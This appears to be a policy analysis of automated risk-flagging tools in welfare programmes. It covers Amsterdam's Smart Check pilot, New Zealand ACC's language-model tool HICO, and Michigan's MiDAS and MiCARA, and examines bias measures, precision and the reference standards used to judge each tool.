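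DWP is now testing a model on a much larger group. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that the department was trying out AI to choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether people already on Universal Credit receive the right amount. DWP says staff will make all the decisions. According to Big Brother Watch, the department expects to review more than two million claimants by the end of the decade. One man told Big Brother Watch that the demands for evidence were a serious "psychological strain", so a false positive in these reviews can have worse effects than a day's delay.

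A correct flag will also be harder to define. A review can find that DWP has paid someone too much, too little or the right amount, as Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains. If DWP counts every changed award as a success for the model, the total will combine fraud with claimants' honest mistakes, DWP's errors and underpayments.

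## Amsterdam's trial of a welfare application risk model

In 2023 Amsterdam tested a machine-learning model, Smart Check, on live welfare applications. The model flagged applications that were likely to contain errors so that staff could investigate before the city paid. Amsterdam dropped the model the same year because the city could not rule out discrimination, whereas DWP kept using its advances model after finding disparities between groups.

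The city opened the project to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests that city officials ran on the real data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) adds interviews. The city's own account, on Openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable to the model.

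### What the city wanted to improve

Without the model, a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. Caseworkers flagged about 7 percent of cases. According to Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator, more than half of the investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

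Amsterdam wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding a problem. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the city also wanted to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

Amsterdam had good reason to be careful because the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

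### Inputs and training labels

Smart Check scored each application on 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that largely adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff can see what raised a score. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

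The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, which the city had labelled as worth investigating or not. Caseworkers had decided whom to investigate, so the data contained nothing about errors in the cases they let through. Staff had also judged the outcomes, and the city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, who heads an AI laboratory at the University of Amsterdam, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes with one ethnic group, the model could wrongly learn that the group commits more fraud.

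A model trained on past decisions can also reverse their bias. The city found that its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, but the first version of the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and foreigners. One possible reason is that the training data recorded caseworkers' needless investigations of Dutch applicants as cases not worth investigating. The model would then have learned to give similar applicants low scores.

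### How the city measured bias

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the flagged applications to see which flags were right, with no consequences for the applicants. Because of verification bias, the test was a poor measure of recall, the share of applications warranting investigation that the model flags.

Whether the model seemed biased, and against whom, depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these rates for the original model:

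| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of sound applicants wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

By the second measure, the model treated Dutch applicants worse, and by the other three it treated non-Dutch applicants worse. The city chose the third, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. (This measure combines two that DWP reports separately, how often the model selects a group and how often those selections are right.)

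No adjustment could have made all four measures equal while the model still made false positives. The rates in the table imply that about 47 percent of the Dutch applicants in the data and 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants deserved investigation. Out of every 1,000 applicants in each group, about 530 Dutch and 403 non-Dutch applicants therefore had sound applications. If the model wrongly flagged 150 per 1,000 in each group, it would be fair by the city's measure, but a non-Dutch applicant with a sound application would have a 37 percent chance of a false flag, compared with 28 percent for a Dutch one. A more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it says that reducing one kind of bias always increases another.

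### Reweighting the training data

By the city's measure, the first model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city tried to fix this by reweighting the training data, making some cases count more than others.

Suppose the training data contain 600 cases of Western nationals and 400 of non-Western nationals. The label "worth investigating" applies to 50 percent of the Western cases and 60 percent of the non-Western cases, or 54 percent of all cases. Developers could count each Western case with that label as 1.08 cases and each non-Western case with it as 0.9, then adjust the cases without the label in the opposite direction. The label would then apply to 54 percent of the weighted cases in each group, and the model would be less likely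 to give high scores for characteristics common among non-Western nationals.

Reweighting leaves the labels unchanged and removes the gap between groups whether it came from caseworkers' bias or a real difference in how many applications contained errors. It also helps only with the characteristic that developers choose. In Amsterdam, the nationality gap almost disappeared, but men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still treat smaller groups unfairly, such as women with a migration background.

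In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. Before the pilot ended, the city stated in *Researchworthiness*, the public Algorithm Register entry on Smart Check, that the model could select applications for investigation better than a staff member could.

### The live pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the reweighted model in the spring and summer of 2023. An enforcement employee first checked whether each flagged application deserved investigation. If it did, a second employee investigated, and a third, from the income department, made the decision. Staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged. The city planned training and written instructions to guard against automation bias, but staff knew which applications the model had flagged, which British caseworkers who handle advances do not.

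Sources disagree about how the pilot was designed. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Algorithm Register's description fits the second account better, because the enforcement check came after the flag. Any comparison with caseworkers therefore probably depends on their earlier results, which came from different applications.

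In that comparison, Lighthouse Reports found that the model mainly increased the number of investigations, although it was meant to reduce them. The share of flagged applications that deserved investigation barely changed. More than half of caseworkers' investigations had found no wrongdoing, so the model's precision was probably also below 50 percent.

The bias also changed direction:

| Who made the selection | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
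|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, past applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, past data | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The city's summary of its final evaluation differs from Lighthouse Reports' account. According to the summary on Openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts may count false positives at different stages. If the enforcement employee rejected many incorrect flags, that screening could have reduced needless full investigations even though the model flagged more people. Lighthouse Reports' account deserves more weight on the model itself because it explains its measures and bases them on results the city supplied.

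### Why the earlier results did not hold

The excess of flags is the easier problem to explain. More than half of the training cases were labeled "worth investigating", but caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of cases. If 7 percent of new applications deserved investigation, a model with the first version's recall and false positive rate for Dutch applicants would flag about 270 of every 1,000 applications, and nearly nine in ten of those flags would be wrong. These are not the pilot's results, because the pilot used the reweighted model, but they show how a threshold that suits old investigations can be far too low for ordinary applications. The city could have raised the threshold to reduce the number of flags.

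The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Reweighting applies a fixed correction based on the gap in the old data. If the gap was smaller among the 2023 applicants, the correction would have been too large and left Dutch applicants worse off. An overly large correction does not easily explain the reversal between men and women, because the city had not reweighted by sex.

Some of the change may also be due to chance. For example, if the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 100 of the women and 82 of the men, the gap would be 22 percent. A model that treated the sexes alike would still produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 16 percent of the time. The same percentage gap would be stronger evidence if there were more false flags. A pilot of this size could therefore raise serious concern about bias without settling whether the model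 was biased, which is consistent with the city calling its own analysis inconclusive.

### Officials, caseworkers and the clients' council

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, conceded the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. He and others on the project wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. Bodaar later said it had perhaps been unwise to start with such a complicated system, and that the city would not use AI to assess welfare applicants again.

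The Pulitzer Center quotes none of the caseworkers who handled the flags, and the city's summary includes no survey of them. It is therefore unknown how accurate caseworkers thought the flags were, or how often the first enforcement check rejected one. The rejection rate would have shown whether staff were checking the flags or simply passing them on.

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, opposed the project from early on. After several meetings with the developers, it called on the city in March 2022 to stop the project. The council argued that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so processing every applicant's personal data was disproportionate. It also objected to variables such as year of birth. The developers removed age and some other variables but continued. De Koning thought the council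 would never have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" about the benefit system. But the council's argument about proportion was reasoned, because high precision is hard to reach when so few applications are fraudulent.

### Careful testing or a bad idea

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced in November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot, and the city council agreed in April 2024. He stopped it because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. No pilot could have met that standard, and the caseworkers did not meet it either. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping meant returning to a process with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff.

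The city estimated that the whole project, including the years of development, cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. The pilot revealed a failure that tests on past data had missed, before the city expanded the model, but it also exposed real applicants to needless investigation. The city could have learned more at less risk by scoring new applications without showing caseworkers the scores, letting them make their usual selections, and then checking a random sample of all applicants. It could then have compared the model directly with its staff and estimated what both had missed.

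De Zwart draws the opposite lesson, arguing that the city used every recommended safeguard on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea", because past data cannot show what a particular person will do. He would prefer a model used to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues more broadly that risk profiling has systematically led to human rights violations, including in social security. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews such systems, would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions.

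The pilot cannot settle this dispute. The failure of one model with a badly set threshold does not show that every such model will fail. A better result would not have answered the objection that the city should not profile applicants at all, or shown that the model was lawful. TU Eindhoven's *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) treats the overlap between statistical fairness and the legal test for discrimination as a separate question. The pilot does support a narrower conclusion, that an agency should test a bias correction on new applications before relying on it.

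### What selects applications now

Caseworkers again choose which applications to investigate. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that this process also discriminates, adding that the council had always said so. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but by mid-2025 had postponed it several times.

In *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a mid-2024 letter from Gemeente Amsterdam to the city council, Groot Wassink wrote that a second person checks every decision on an application. This check can catch a wrong refusal, but it does little about biased selection for investigation, because an applicant can be investigated needlessly and still get the right decision.

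The letter also describes a planned pilot that would add random checks to the ones staff start in response to a particular signal. If the city investigates both kinds in the same way, it can compare how often each leads to the discovery of a problem, and for which groups. It could also estimate the base rate of problems, which it could not do from caseworkers' past selections or Smart Check's training data.

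## A language model that flags injury claims for review in New Zealand

The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), New Zealand's public injury insurer, covers accidents regardless of fault and pays weekly compensation to people whose injuries keep them from working. Since June 2026 it has used a large language model, a type of AI that reads and writes ordinary text, to find people whose payments staff might stop. The tool reads the notes in a person's file, unlike Amsterdam's model, which scored applicants on recorded characteristics.

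ACC calls the tool HICO (Highly Influenceable Claims Outcomes). Most of what the public knows about it comes from internal documents that ACC released to the broadcaster RNZ. *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants* (Bradley, 2026) describes these documents. ACC blacked out the prompts, the written instructions to the model, to prevent "improper gain or improper advantage", so outsiders cannot see what the model treats as a reason to suspend.

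### From medical notes to a suspension

By mid-2025, about 24,500 people had been on weekly compensation for more than a year, roughly twice as many as a decade earlier, and the government wanted the number to fall. In its turnaround plan for 2025/26, ACC promised to make more use of analytics to identify people who were at risk of joining this group and "who may no longer be eligible for support". HICO fits that description, though the plan does not name it.

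The trial began in October 2025. ACC limited it to people with bruises, sprains or strains who had received weekly compensation for 70 to 365 days. They also needed a high-tech scan from the past six months and a current medical certificate showing that they would remain unfit for work. ACC excluded serious, complex and sensitive claims.

The model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, read each claimant's medical records, scan results and correspondence with doctors and other providers. It also read transcripts of calls in which case managers asked about the claimant's recovery. It then sorted each claim into one of three groups: "suspend", "client on track" or "cannot assess". A claim marked "suspend" went to a case manager as a high-priority task. The case manager had 72 hours to review it and could refer it to a clinical advisor.

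Suppose a roofer sprains his shoulder in a fall and is still off work four months later, when a scan shows a worn tendon. Everyone may agree that he is unfit for work but disagree about whether the fall or ordinary wear is the cause. The cause matters because section 117 of the Accident Compensation Act lets ACC stop payments if the covered injury no longer explains why he can't work. A flag on his claim is harder to check than one on undeclared earnings because two doctors could read the same scan differently.

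The original diagnosis may also be wrong. Warren Forster, a lawyer who represents ACC claimants, raised this in RNZ's *ACC's use of AI to help decide who gets help shocks advocate* (2025). Someone who has been off work for a very long time with a recorded sprain may have an undiagnosed torn tendon or slipped disc. ACC should then correct the diagnosis and keep paying if the accident caused the damage. A model that treats a long absence as a sign of ineligibility will therefore flag some of the people who most need another scan.

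### Three versions and an ambiguous 80 percent

ACC tested three versions of HICO, changing the prompts and the criteria for selecting claims. The first version flagged far too many claims. Bradley writes that it had "roughly 80 percent flagged for potential suspension", which staff later found to be false positives. This could mean that the model flagged 80 percent of the claims it screened, or that 80 percent of its flags were wrong.

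NEWS WIRE's *ACC is using an AI tool to find injured New Zealanders* (2026), an AI-written summary of Bradley's report, treats the figure as the share of claims flagged and adds that most of those flags were wrong. This interpretation of the figure is more likely, because Bradley gives the third version's figure, about half, as a share of the claims selected for screening.

The two readings may not differ much in practice. If 15 of every 100 screened claims deserved suspension, a tool that flagged 80 of the 100 could correctly flag at most 15, so at least 81 percent of its flags would be wrong.

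The second version flagged far fewer claims. ACC chose the third, which it called more "balanced". On the same assumption, a tool that flags half of all claims cannot have a precision above 30 percent. With DWP's model, officials can move a numerical threshold and predict how many more people it will flag. The effect of rewording a prompt is harder to predict, so ACC would need to recheck a sample of claims whenever it changed the prompt or replaced the language model with a newer one.

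### What the 23.5 percent means

Clinical advisors recommended suspension in about 15 percent of the claims that staff reviewed without HICO and 23.5 percent of those reviewed with it. Bradley calls the model "much better" than staff at finding such claims. Still, more than three quarters of the claims reviewed with HICO led to no recommendation to suspend.

The value of this result depends on how staff chose the claims behind the 15 percent figure, which is unclear. If they picked claims that looked doubtful, HICO picked better than they did. If they reviewed every eligible claim, HICO mainly saved labour. In that second case, a full manual review of 1,000 claims would lead to 150 recommendations. HICO would flag 500 of those claims, and reviewing them would lead to about 118 recommendations. ACC would do half the reviews and miss about 32 of the 150 recommendations.

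It is also unclear whether the two groups of claims were alike. Every claim in the HICO trial came with a recent scan, and scans often give advisors a reason to suspend. NEWS WIRE's *ACC suspension letters near 70,000 this year, four times the 2021 total* (2026), another AI-written summary, reports Forster's view that advisors often blame a degenerative condition instead of the sprain. Suppose advisors recommend suspension in 23.5 percent of claims with a recent scan and 11 percent of claims without one. If a third of the manually reviewed claims had a recent scan, the manual rate would be about 15 percent, and the scans would explain the whole gap.

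Some of the increase may also have happened without HICO if the 15 percent comes from an earlier period. ACC sent more than twice as many suspension letters in 2025 as in 2024, so advisors may have been growing stricter anyway.

Neither percentage comes with a number of claims, so chance can't be ruled out as the cause of the gap. A gap this large would arise by chance about 13 percent of the time with 100 claims in each group, but less than 0.1 percent of the time with 500 in each.

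### A question that assumes the answer

ACC also gave staff prepared wording for referring claims to a clinical advisor, telling them to ask "why you think incapacity is not related to the covered injury". Whether "you" means the case manager or the advisor, the wording implies that the injury is not the cause. A case manager who thinks the roofer's fall probably is the cause has no obvious place to write that.

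The prepared question for the advisor was more neutral: whether the clinical information supported the view that the person's symptoms were due to the covered injury. But the advisor would read it knowing that a colleague had referred the claim, and perhaps knowing why that colleague doubted it.

The prepared wording matters because the trial uses the advisor's recommendation as its reference standard. If the wording sways advisors, it raises both the tool's measured success and the number of wrong suspensions. Suppose 15 percent of claims in both groups deserved suspension, and advisors found all of them. If the wording also led advisors to recommend suspension wrongly in one in ten of the remaining HICO claims, they would recommend it in 23.5 percent of HICO claims overall. If staff used the same wording for claims they chose themselves, it would inflate both groups' figures and would not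 explain the gap between them. DWP avoids part of this problem by not telling caseworkers which requests its model selected.

Even the neutral question differs from the test that ACC says it applies. In reply to an information request, ACC said it must use "independent and expert evidence", preferably from the treating provider or another clinician who has assessed the person, and that this evidence "must clearly establish" that the covered injury is no longer the cause. If the roofer's file has little evidence, an advisor could honestly answer that it does not support a link to the fall. But that answer would not clearly establish that the injury from the fall is no longer the cause, so the roofer should keep his payments until someone finds out more.

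ACC's aims for the trial made this confusion more likely. According to the internal documents, the model should correctly identify claims that advisors could suspend "quickly", and the trial was meant to "increase the percentage" of decisions to suspend under section 117. A tool could increase that percentage by finding more people who are no longer eligible, or by finding people whose files contain too little evidence to support their claims. To tell these apart, ACC could ask clinicians outside the project to judge a mix of flagged and unflagged claims without seeing the labels or the prepared wording. Including unflagged claims would also let ACC estimate the model's recall.

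### The risks ACC listed, and its defence

After the trial, ACC listed several risks of using the model more widely. The model could "hallucinate", or report something that is not in the file, such as the result of a scan the roofer never had. Its performance could worsen as real claims came to differ from its training data. Staff could rely on it too much, and its results could be unfair to Māori, New Zealand's Indigenous people.

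ACC analysed the trial and found that the tool behaved fairly across gender, age and ethnicity. But some age bands had too few people for a firm conclusion, and ACC planned a fuller assessment once it had more data. The reported finding does not include how ACC measured fairness, and Amsterdam's results showed how much the choice of measure can matter.

ACC also identified a risk that it had not clearly explained to staff how the tool was used. This makes over-reliance more likely, because a case manager who thinks "suspend" is a medical conclusion may look only for evidence that supports it. Knowing that about three in four reviews end without a recommendation to suspend gives case managers good reason to read the file with an open mind.

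ACC's main defence is that people make every decision. Michael Dreyer, its deputy chief executive for technology and data, told RNZ that only a case manager can recommend suspension, and that a review can also lead to extra rehabilitation or financial support. *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions* (Walton, 2026) reports that another deputy chief executive, Michael Frampton, described HICO as a more efficient way to choose claims for reviews that ACC has always done.

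The results partly support this defence. They show that staff do not act on every flag, but not how often staff accept a wrong one. Dreyer's description also does not fit well with the trial, in which the model itself put claims into a group called "suspend".

No published survey covers what case managers or advisors think of the flags. The Otago Daily Times' *Doctors plan strike as ACC refuses rights to speak about concerns* (2026) reported in July that more than 50 senior doctors who work as medical advisors for ACC planned to strike, partly because ACC would not guarantee them protection if they raised concerns. The dispute was not about HICO, but if advisors are reluctant to raise concerns, ACC is less likely to hear about a pattern of bad flags.

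### Results since June 2026

ACC now applies HICO to people who have received weekly compensation for 50 days or more, down from 70 in the trial. HICO still screens only minor injuries. The lower threshold could reduce precision, because more people will still be recovering from the sprain itself after seven weeks than after ten.

Bradley gives the number of claims flagged since June as 2,177 in one place and 2,117 in another. Frampton later put it at 2,100 and gave the first figures on outcomes. Half of the reviews led to no change. In the other half, ACC increased, modified or suspended the person's entitlements, but Frampton could not say how often it did each.

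The tool's precision is therefore 50 percent only if any change counts as a success. If the flag means "this person may no longer be eligible", a review that ends in more support shows that the flag was wrong, even though the review was worthwhile. If the trial's rate of 23.5 percent still held, about 490 of the 2,100 claims would have led to a recommendation to suspend. The true number of suspensions could range from a few to about 1,050.

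Frampton called 2,100 a small number beside the 105,000 new claims for weekly compensation in the past year. By that comparison, HICO affects few claimants overall, but it may still flag a large share of the claims it screens. If the live version flags half of them, as the third trial version did, it has screened only about 4,200 claims.

Forster accuses ACC of using HICO to cut costs aggressively, and the growing number of suspension letters has added to the suspicion:

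| Year | Suspension letters |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 17,310 |
| 2024 | 26,305 |
| 2025 | 54,139 |
| 2026, first ten months | 68,147 |

HICO can explain very little of this increase. The number had already doubled in 2025, and the tool's trial covered only the last three months of that year. Even if every flag since June had led to a suspension, those claims would account for about 3 percent of the 2026 letters. Frampton adds that ACC sends the same letter to people who reach pension age and recently began sending it when a medical certificate expires.

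Forster's stronger objection is to what ACC uses the model to find. He told RNZ that the technology could look for missed diagnoses or missing treatment, but that ACC is "effectively selecting people to exit". He also believes that thousands of claimants may not know that AI played a part in their suspension. "Thousands" looks too high for HICO, since there were about 2,100 flags and half led to no change. But claimants who do not know about the flag cannot challenge how ACC chose their claim for review.

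### Suspensions overturned on review

A claimant who disagrees with a suspension can ask for an independent review. There are no figures yet on reviews for people HICO flagged, and few of those reviews are likely to have finished. Daniel Wood, an advocate for claimants, estimates in RNZ's *ACC's financial squeeze* (2025) that a review takes at least six to eight months. Someone who lost payments in July 2026 might not get a decision until early 2027.

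ACC reports in its 2026/27 plan that 73 percent of formal reviews "indicate ACC is making the right decisions". This is only a rough guide, because it covers all kinds of decisions, almost all of them made before the full release of HICO. Forster, a lawyer, says that most of his clients with recent suspensions used medical evidence to get them overturned. His clients are probably not typical, since he may take the stronger cases and many other people give up.

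A case unrelated to HICO shows how a clinical opinion can fail as a reference standard. In January 2025, about five years after Jacob Hamlin had a concussion, ACC stopped his payments because a neurologist had attributed his symptoms to earlier conditions. A trial like HICO's would have counted the suspension as a success. Hamlin then got a second opinion that the concussion was the cause, and an independent review overturned ACC's decision in about October. ACC resumed his weekly payments on 1 December, after RNZ asked about the case. Hamlin said he would probably have lost without health insurance to pay for the specialist reports.

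ACC could find out how often this happens to people HICO flags. It already records the result of each review, with separate codes for decisions overturned as "incorrect" and those overturned because of "new information". It could match these codes to HICO's flags and compare the results with those for other suspensions. For people who never ask for a review, ACC would have to follow up a sample, because it does not systematically track what happens to people after they leave.

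## Unemployment and food-benefit flags in Michigan and Nevada

In New Zealand, ACC's model can mark a claim "suspend", but a person has to agree before the payments stop. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to accuse people of fraud without requiring a person to agree. MiDAS is the main reason critics distrust the AI tool that another Michigan agency now uses to check food benefits.

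### How MiDAS turned mismatched records into fraud findings

According to an advocacy group cited in Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), MiDAS treated any discrepancy in a claimant's data as fraud, however minor, and the claimant had ten days to respond. The group says the system also averaged a claimant's income instead of looking at individual pay cheques, which created false discrepancies.

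Suppose a cook earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other seven weeks and truthfully reports no earnings. Averaging her pay over the whole quarter gives $500 a week, so it looks as if she hid $500 in every week she claimed. Anyone who looked at her pay cheques would see the mistake. But Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, told Michigan Advance that claimants could get a person to review their case only by appealing to an administrative law judge.

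The agency used MiDAS to accuse about 40,000 people in the system's first two years, and demanded roughly five times what it had paid them. More than 1,000 people declared bankruptcy, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*.

A later review of about 22,000 fraud findings concluded that 93 percent did not involve fraud, so the system's precision on those cases was about 7 percent. Michigan Advance credits the review to the state's Auditor General, while Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* calls it a state review. Neither account explains how the reviewers chose the cases, so the rate may be different for the unreviewed findings. But if the roughly 20,500 findings that did not involve fraud each concerned a different person among the 40,000 people accused, at least half of the accusations were wrong, even if every unreviewed one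 was right. Some of these people may have been overpaid by honest mistake, but that would not justify accusing them of fraud.

Correcting the false accusations took most of a decade. Michigan finalised a $20 million settlement in 2024. Michigan Public links it to 3,000 wrongly accused people, which works out to about $6,700 each before any legal fees. Michigan Advance mentions several other lawsuits and settlements, so the total number of people compensated is unclear.

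### What states will pay for errors in food benefits

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps about 36 million Americans buy food. States decide who qualifies, and the federal government has always paid for the benefits. Under a 2025 law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, many states will have to pay part of the cost from October 2027, depending on their payment error rate:

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits |
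|---|---|
| Below 6% | None |
| 6% to 8% | 5% |
| 8% to 10% | 10% |
| Above 10% | 15% |

States can use their error rate for either 2025 or 2026, and those with the highest rates get more time, according to ABC News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026). Blake cites a Brookings Institution estimate that 35 states would have to pay based on their 2025 rates.

Michigan's error rate that year was 9.89 percent. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*, published by a free-market think tank, says the state could owe $300 million. Nevada's rate was 6.22 percent, but The Nevada Independent's *Despite low error rate, Nevada may still need to pay millions* reports that the state expects to pay $44 million a year if it cannot get below 6 percent.

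State reviewers measure the SNAP payment error rate by checking a random sample of households on SNAP each month, and federal staff recheck about half of those cases. State of Michigan's *SNAP Payment Error Rate* defines the rate as the total amount paid in error divided by the total amount paid. Overpayments and underpayments both count, and most are unintentional, so the rate does not measure fraud. Nevada reviews about 160 cases a month and counts an error if the benefit is wrong by $50 or more.

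Underpayments count as errors, so a state gains nothing by paying a family too little. But a family the state wrongly refuses receives no benefit, so it never enters the sample. Reviewers check refusals and closures separately, and those results do not affect what the state has to pay.

Suppose a state pays 100 households $200 a month each, and ten of them are not eligible. A new tool flags 20 households, eight of them ineligible and 12 eligible. The state's error rate then depends on what caseworkers do:

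| Caseworkers' response | Eligible households refused | Payment error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the flags | 0 | 10% |
| Check each flag and refuse only the eight | 0 | 2.2% |
| Refuse all 20 | 12 | 2.5% |

Careful checking lowers the error rate by only 0.3 percentage points more than refusing everyone, and it takes far more staff time. An eligible household that gives up because the state asks for too many documents is also left out of the rate. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* argues that a program can be technically "accurate" and still fail to reach people who need it. A falling error rate is therefore poor evidence that a tool works well for eligible people, though none of this shows that any state is deliberately refusing them.

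### Three older tools tested on random samples

The sample that produces the error rate is also a good reference standard for testing flags, because trained reviewers check every case in it, flagged or not, which avoids verification bias. Thorn, Baier and colleagues (2025) used such samples to test three states' tools in *Understanding Risk Assessment in Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Payment Accuracy*, a study for the US Department of Agriculture. For each tool, they took a sample from a year before the state introduced the tool and worked out which cases it would have flagged.

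These tools apply simple rules. Kansas, for example, flagged households of three or four people with benefits of at least $400 and more than $400 in earnings or child support. The study's counts give these results:

| | Kansas | Missouri | Rhode Island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in the sample | 959 | 869 | 984 |
| Base rate of payment errors | 8% | 38% | 48% |
| Cases flagged | 57 | 157 | 889 |
| Correct flags | 13 | 107 | 406 |
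| Precision | 23% | 68% | 46% |
| Recall | 16% | 32% | 86% |

The base rates are high partly because the researchers counted errors of any size, while the official rate leaves out small ones.

Kansas's tool has the lowest precision, but it finds errors 2.7 times as often as random selection would, compared with 1.8 times for Missouri's. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Understanding Risk Assessment in SNAP Payment Accuracy* calls Rhode Island's tool "effective at identifying cases with errors". That is too generous, because the tool flags 90 percent of all cases but finds only 86 percent of the errors, and flagging the same number at random would find about 90 percent.

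Rhode Island's tool may do better if errors are measured in dollars. A Michigan official told state senators that households of one or two people account for the most errors in Michigan, but that the largest errors in dollars come from bigger households. If Rhode Island is similar, a tool that flags households of five or more could miss many small errors and still catch expensive ones. The researchers also could not fully reproduce rental income, one of the Rhode Island tool's six criteria.

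Thorn and colleagues found inconclusive evidence on whether such tools lower a state's error rate. They could examine this only in Minnesota, which used a tool from 2016 to 2019. They compared Minnesota with six places that had no tool and estimated that the tool lowered the state's error rate by 1.4 percentage points. A simpler analysis of Minnesota's own rates over time showed no lasting drop.

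### Michigan's MiCARA

Michigan has published no such test of its new tool, the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA). MiCARA combines fixed rules with AI built on Google's Vertex AI, and flags apparent errors and inconsistencies before a caseworker approves a SNAP case. David Knezek, chief operating officer of the state's health and human services department, described it to a Senate subcommittee in March 2026.

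Knezek said the tool could target the cases "most likely for fraud", although the state itself has explained that the error rate does not measure fraud. The distinction matters to claimants because a caseworker who thinks a pay figure may be out of date will probably ask for a new payslip, but may doubt everything else in the file if they read the flag as a sign of possible cheating. MiDAS automatically treated possible errors as fraud.

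The department's results are hard to interpret. Knezek said it had done 17,500 reviews in three months, and Blake reports that these identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, or about $9 per review. But in testimony quoted by Michigan Public, Knezek linked the $150,000 to "about 1,500 case reads". If the total came from only those reviews, the yield was about $100 per review. If they were instead the cases that MiCARA flagged, the tool flagged about 9 percent of cases and the yield is still $9 per review.

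A $300 million bill for a 10 percent share implies that Michigan pays out about $3 billion in benefits a year, or about $180 a month for each of its 1.4 million recipients. If the average household has two members, it receives about $360 a month. As a rough benchmark, a reviewer who picked cases at random and caught every error would find about $35 of errors per case at an error rate of 9.89 percent.

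At $9 per review, MiCARA would find only about a quarter as much as that reviewer, either because it misses most errors or because it checks cases that contain unusually few. At $100, it would find almost three times as much, either because it targets cases well or because many of its potential errors are not real. The comparison assumes that the department counted one month of benefits per case. In Wisconsin, where the error rate is much lower, reviewers corrected about $700,000 between April 2022 and December 2024 in 18,109 cases flagged by a rule-based tool, or about $39 per case.

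Even the real errors would be small compared with the reduction Michigan needs. To lower its error rate from 9.89 to 6 percent, the state must prevent about $117 million of errors a year. If each quarter MiCARA found errors totaling $150,000 a month, and those errors would otherwise have continued for 12 months, it would prevent about $7 million a year. At $100 per review, the figure would be far higher, which is another reason for the department to clarify what the 1,500 means.

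To judge the tool, outsiders would need to know:

- its precision and recall, as judged by independent reviewers
- how much of the $150,000 was overpayment and how much underpayment
- how many flagged applicants the state refused, and whether those refusals were correct
- how long staff took to check a flag.

Michigan could measure precision and recall by running MiCARA on the cases in its monthly random sample, without showing reviewers the flags. It would have to use the case details as they stood before approval, because that is when caseworkers see the flags.

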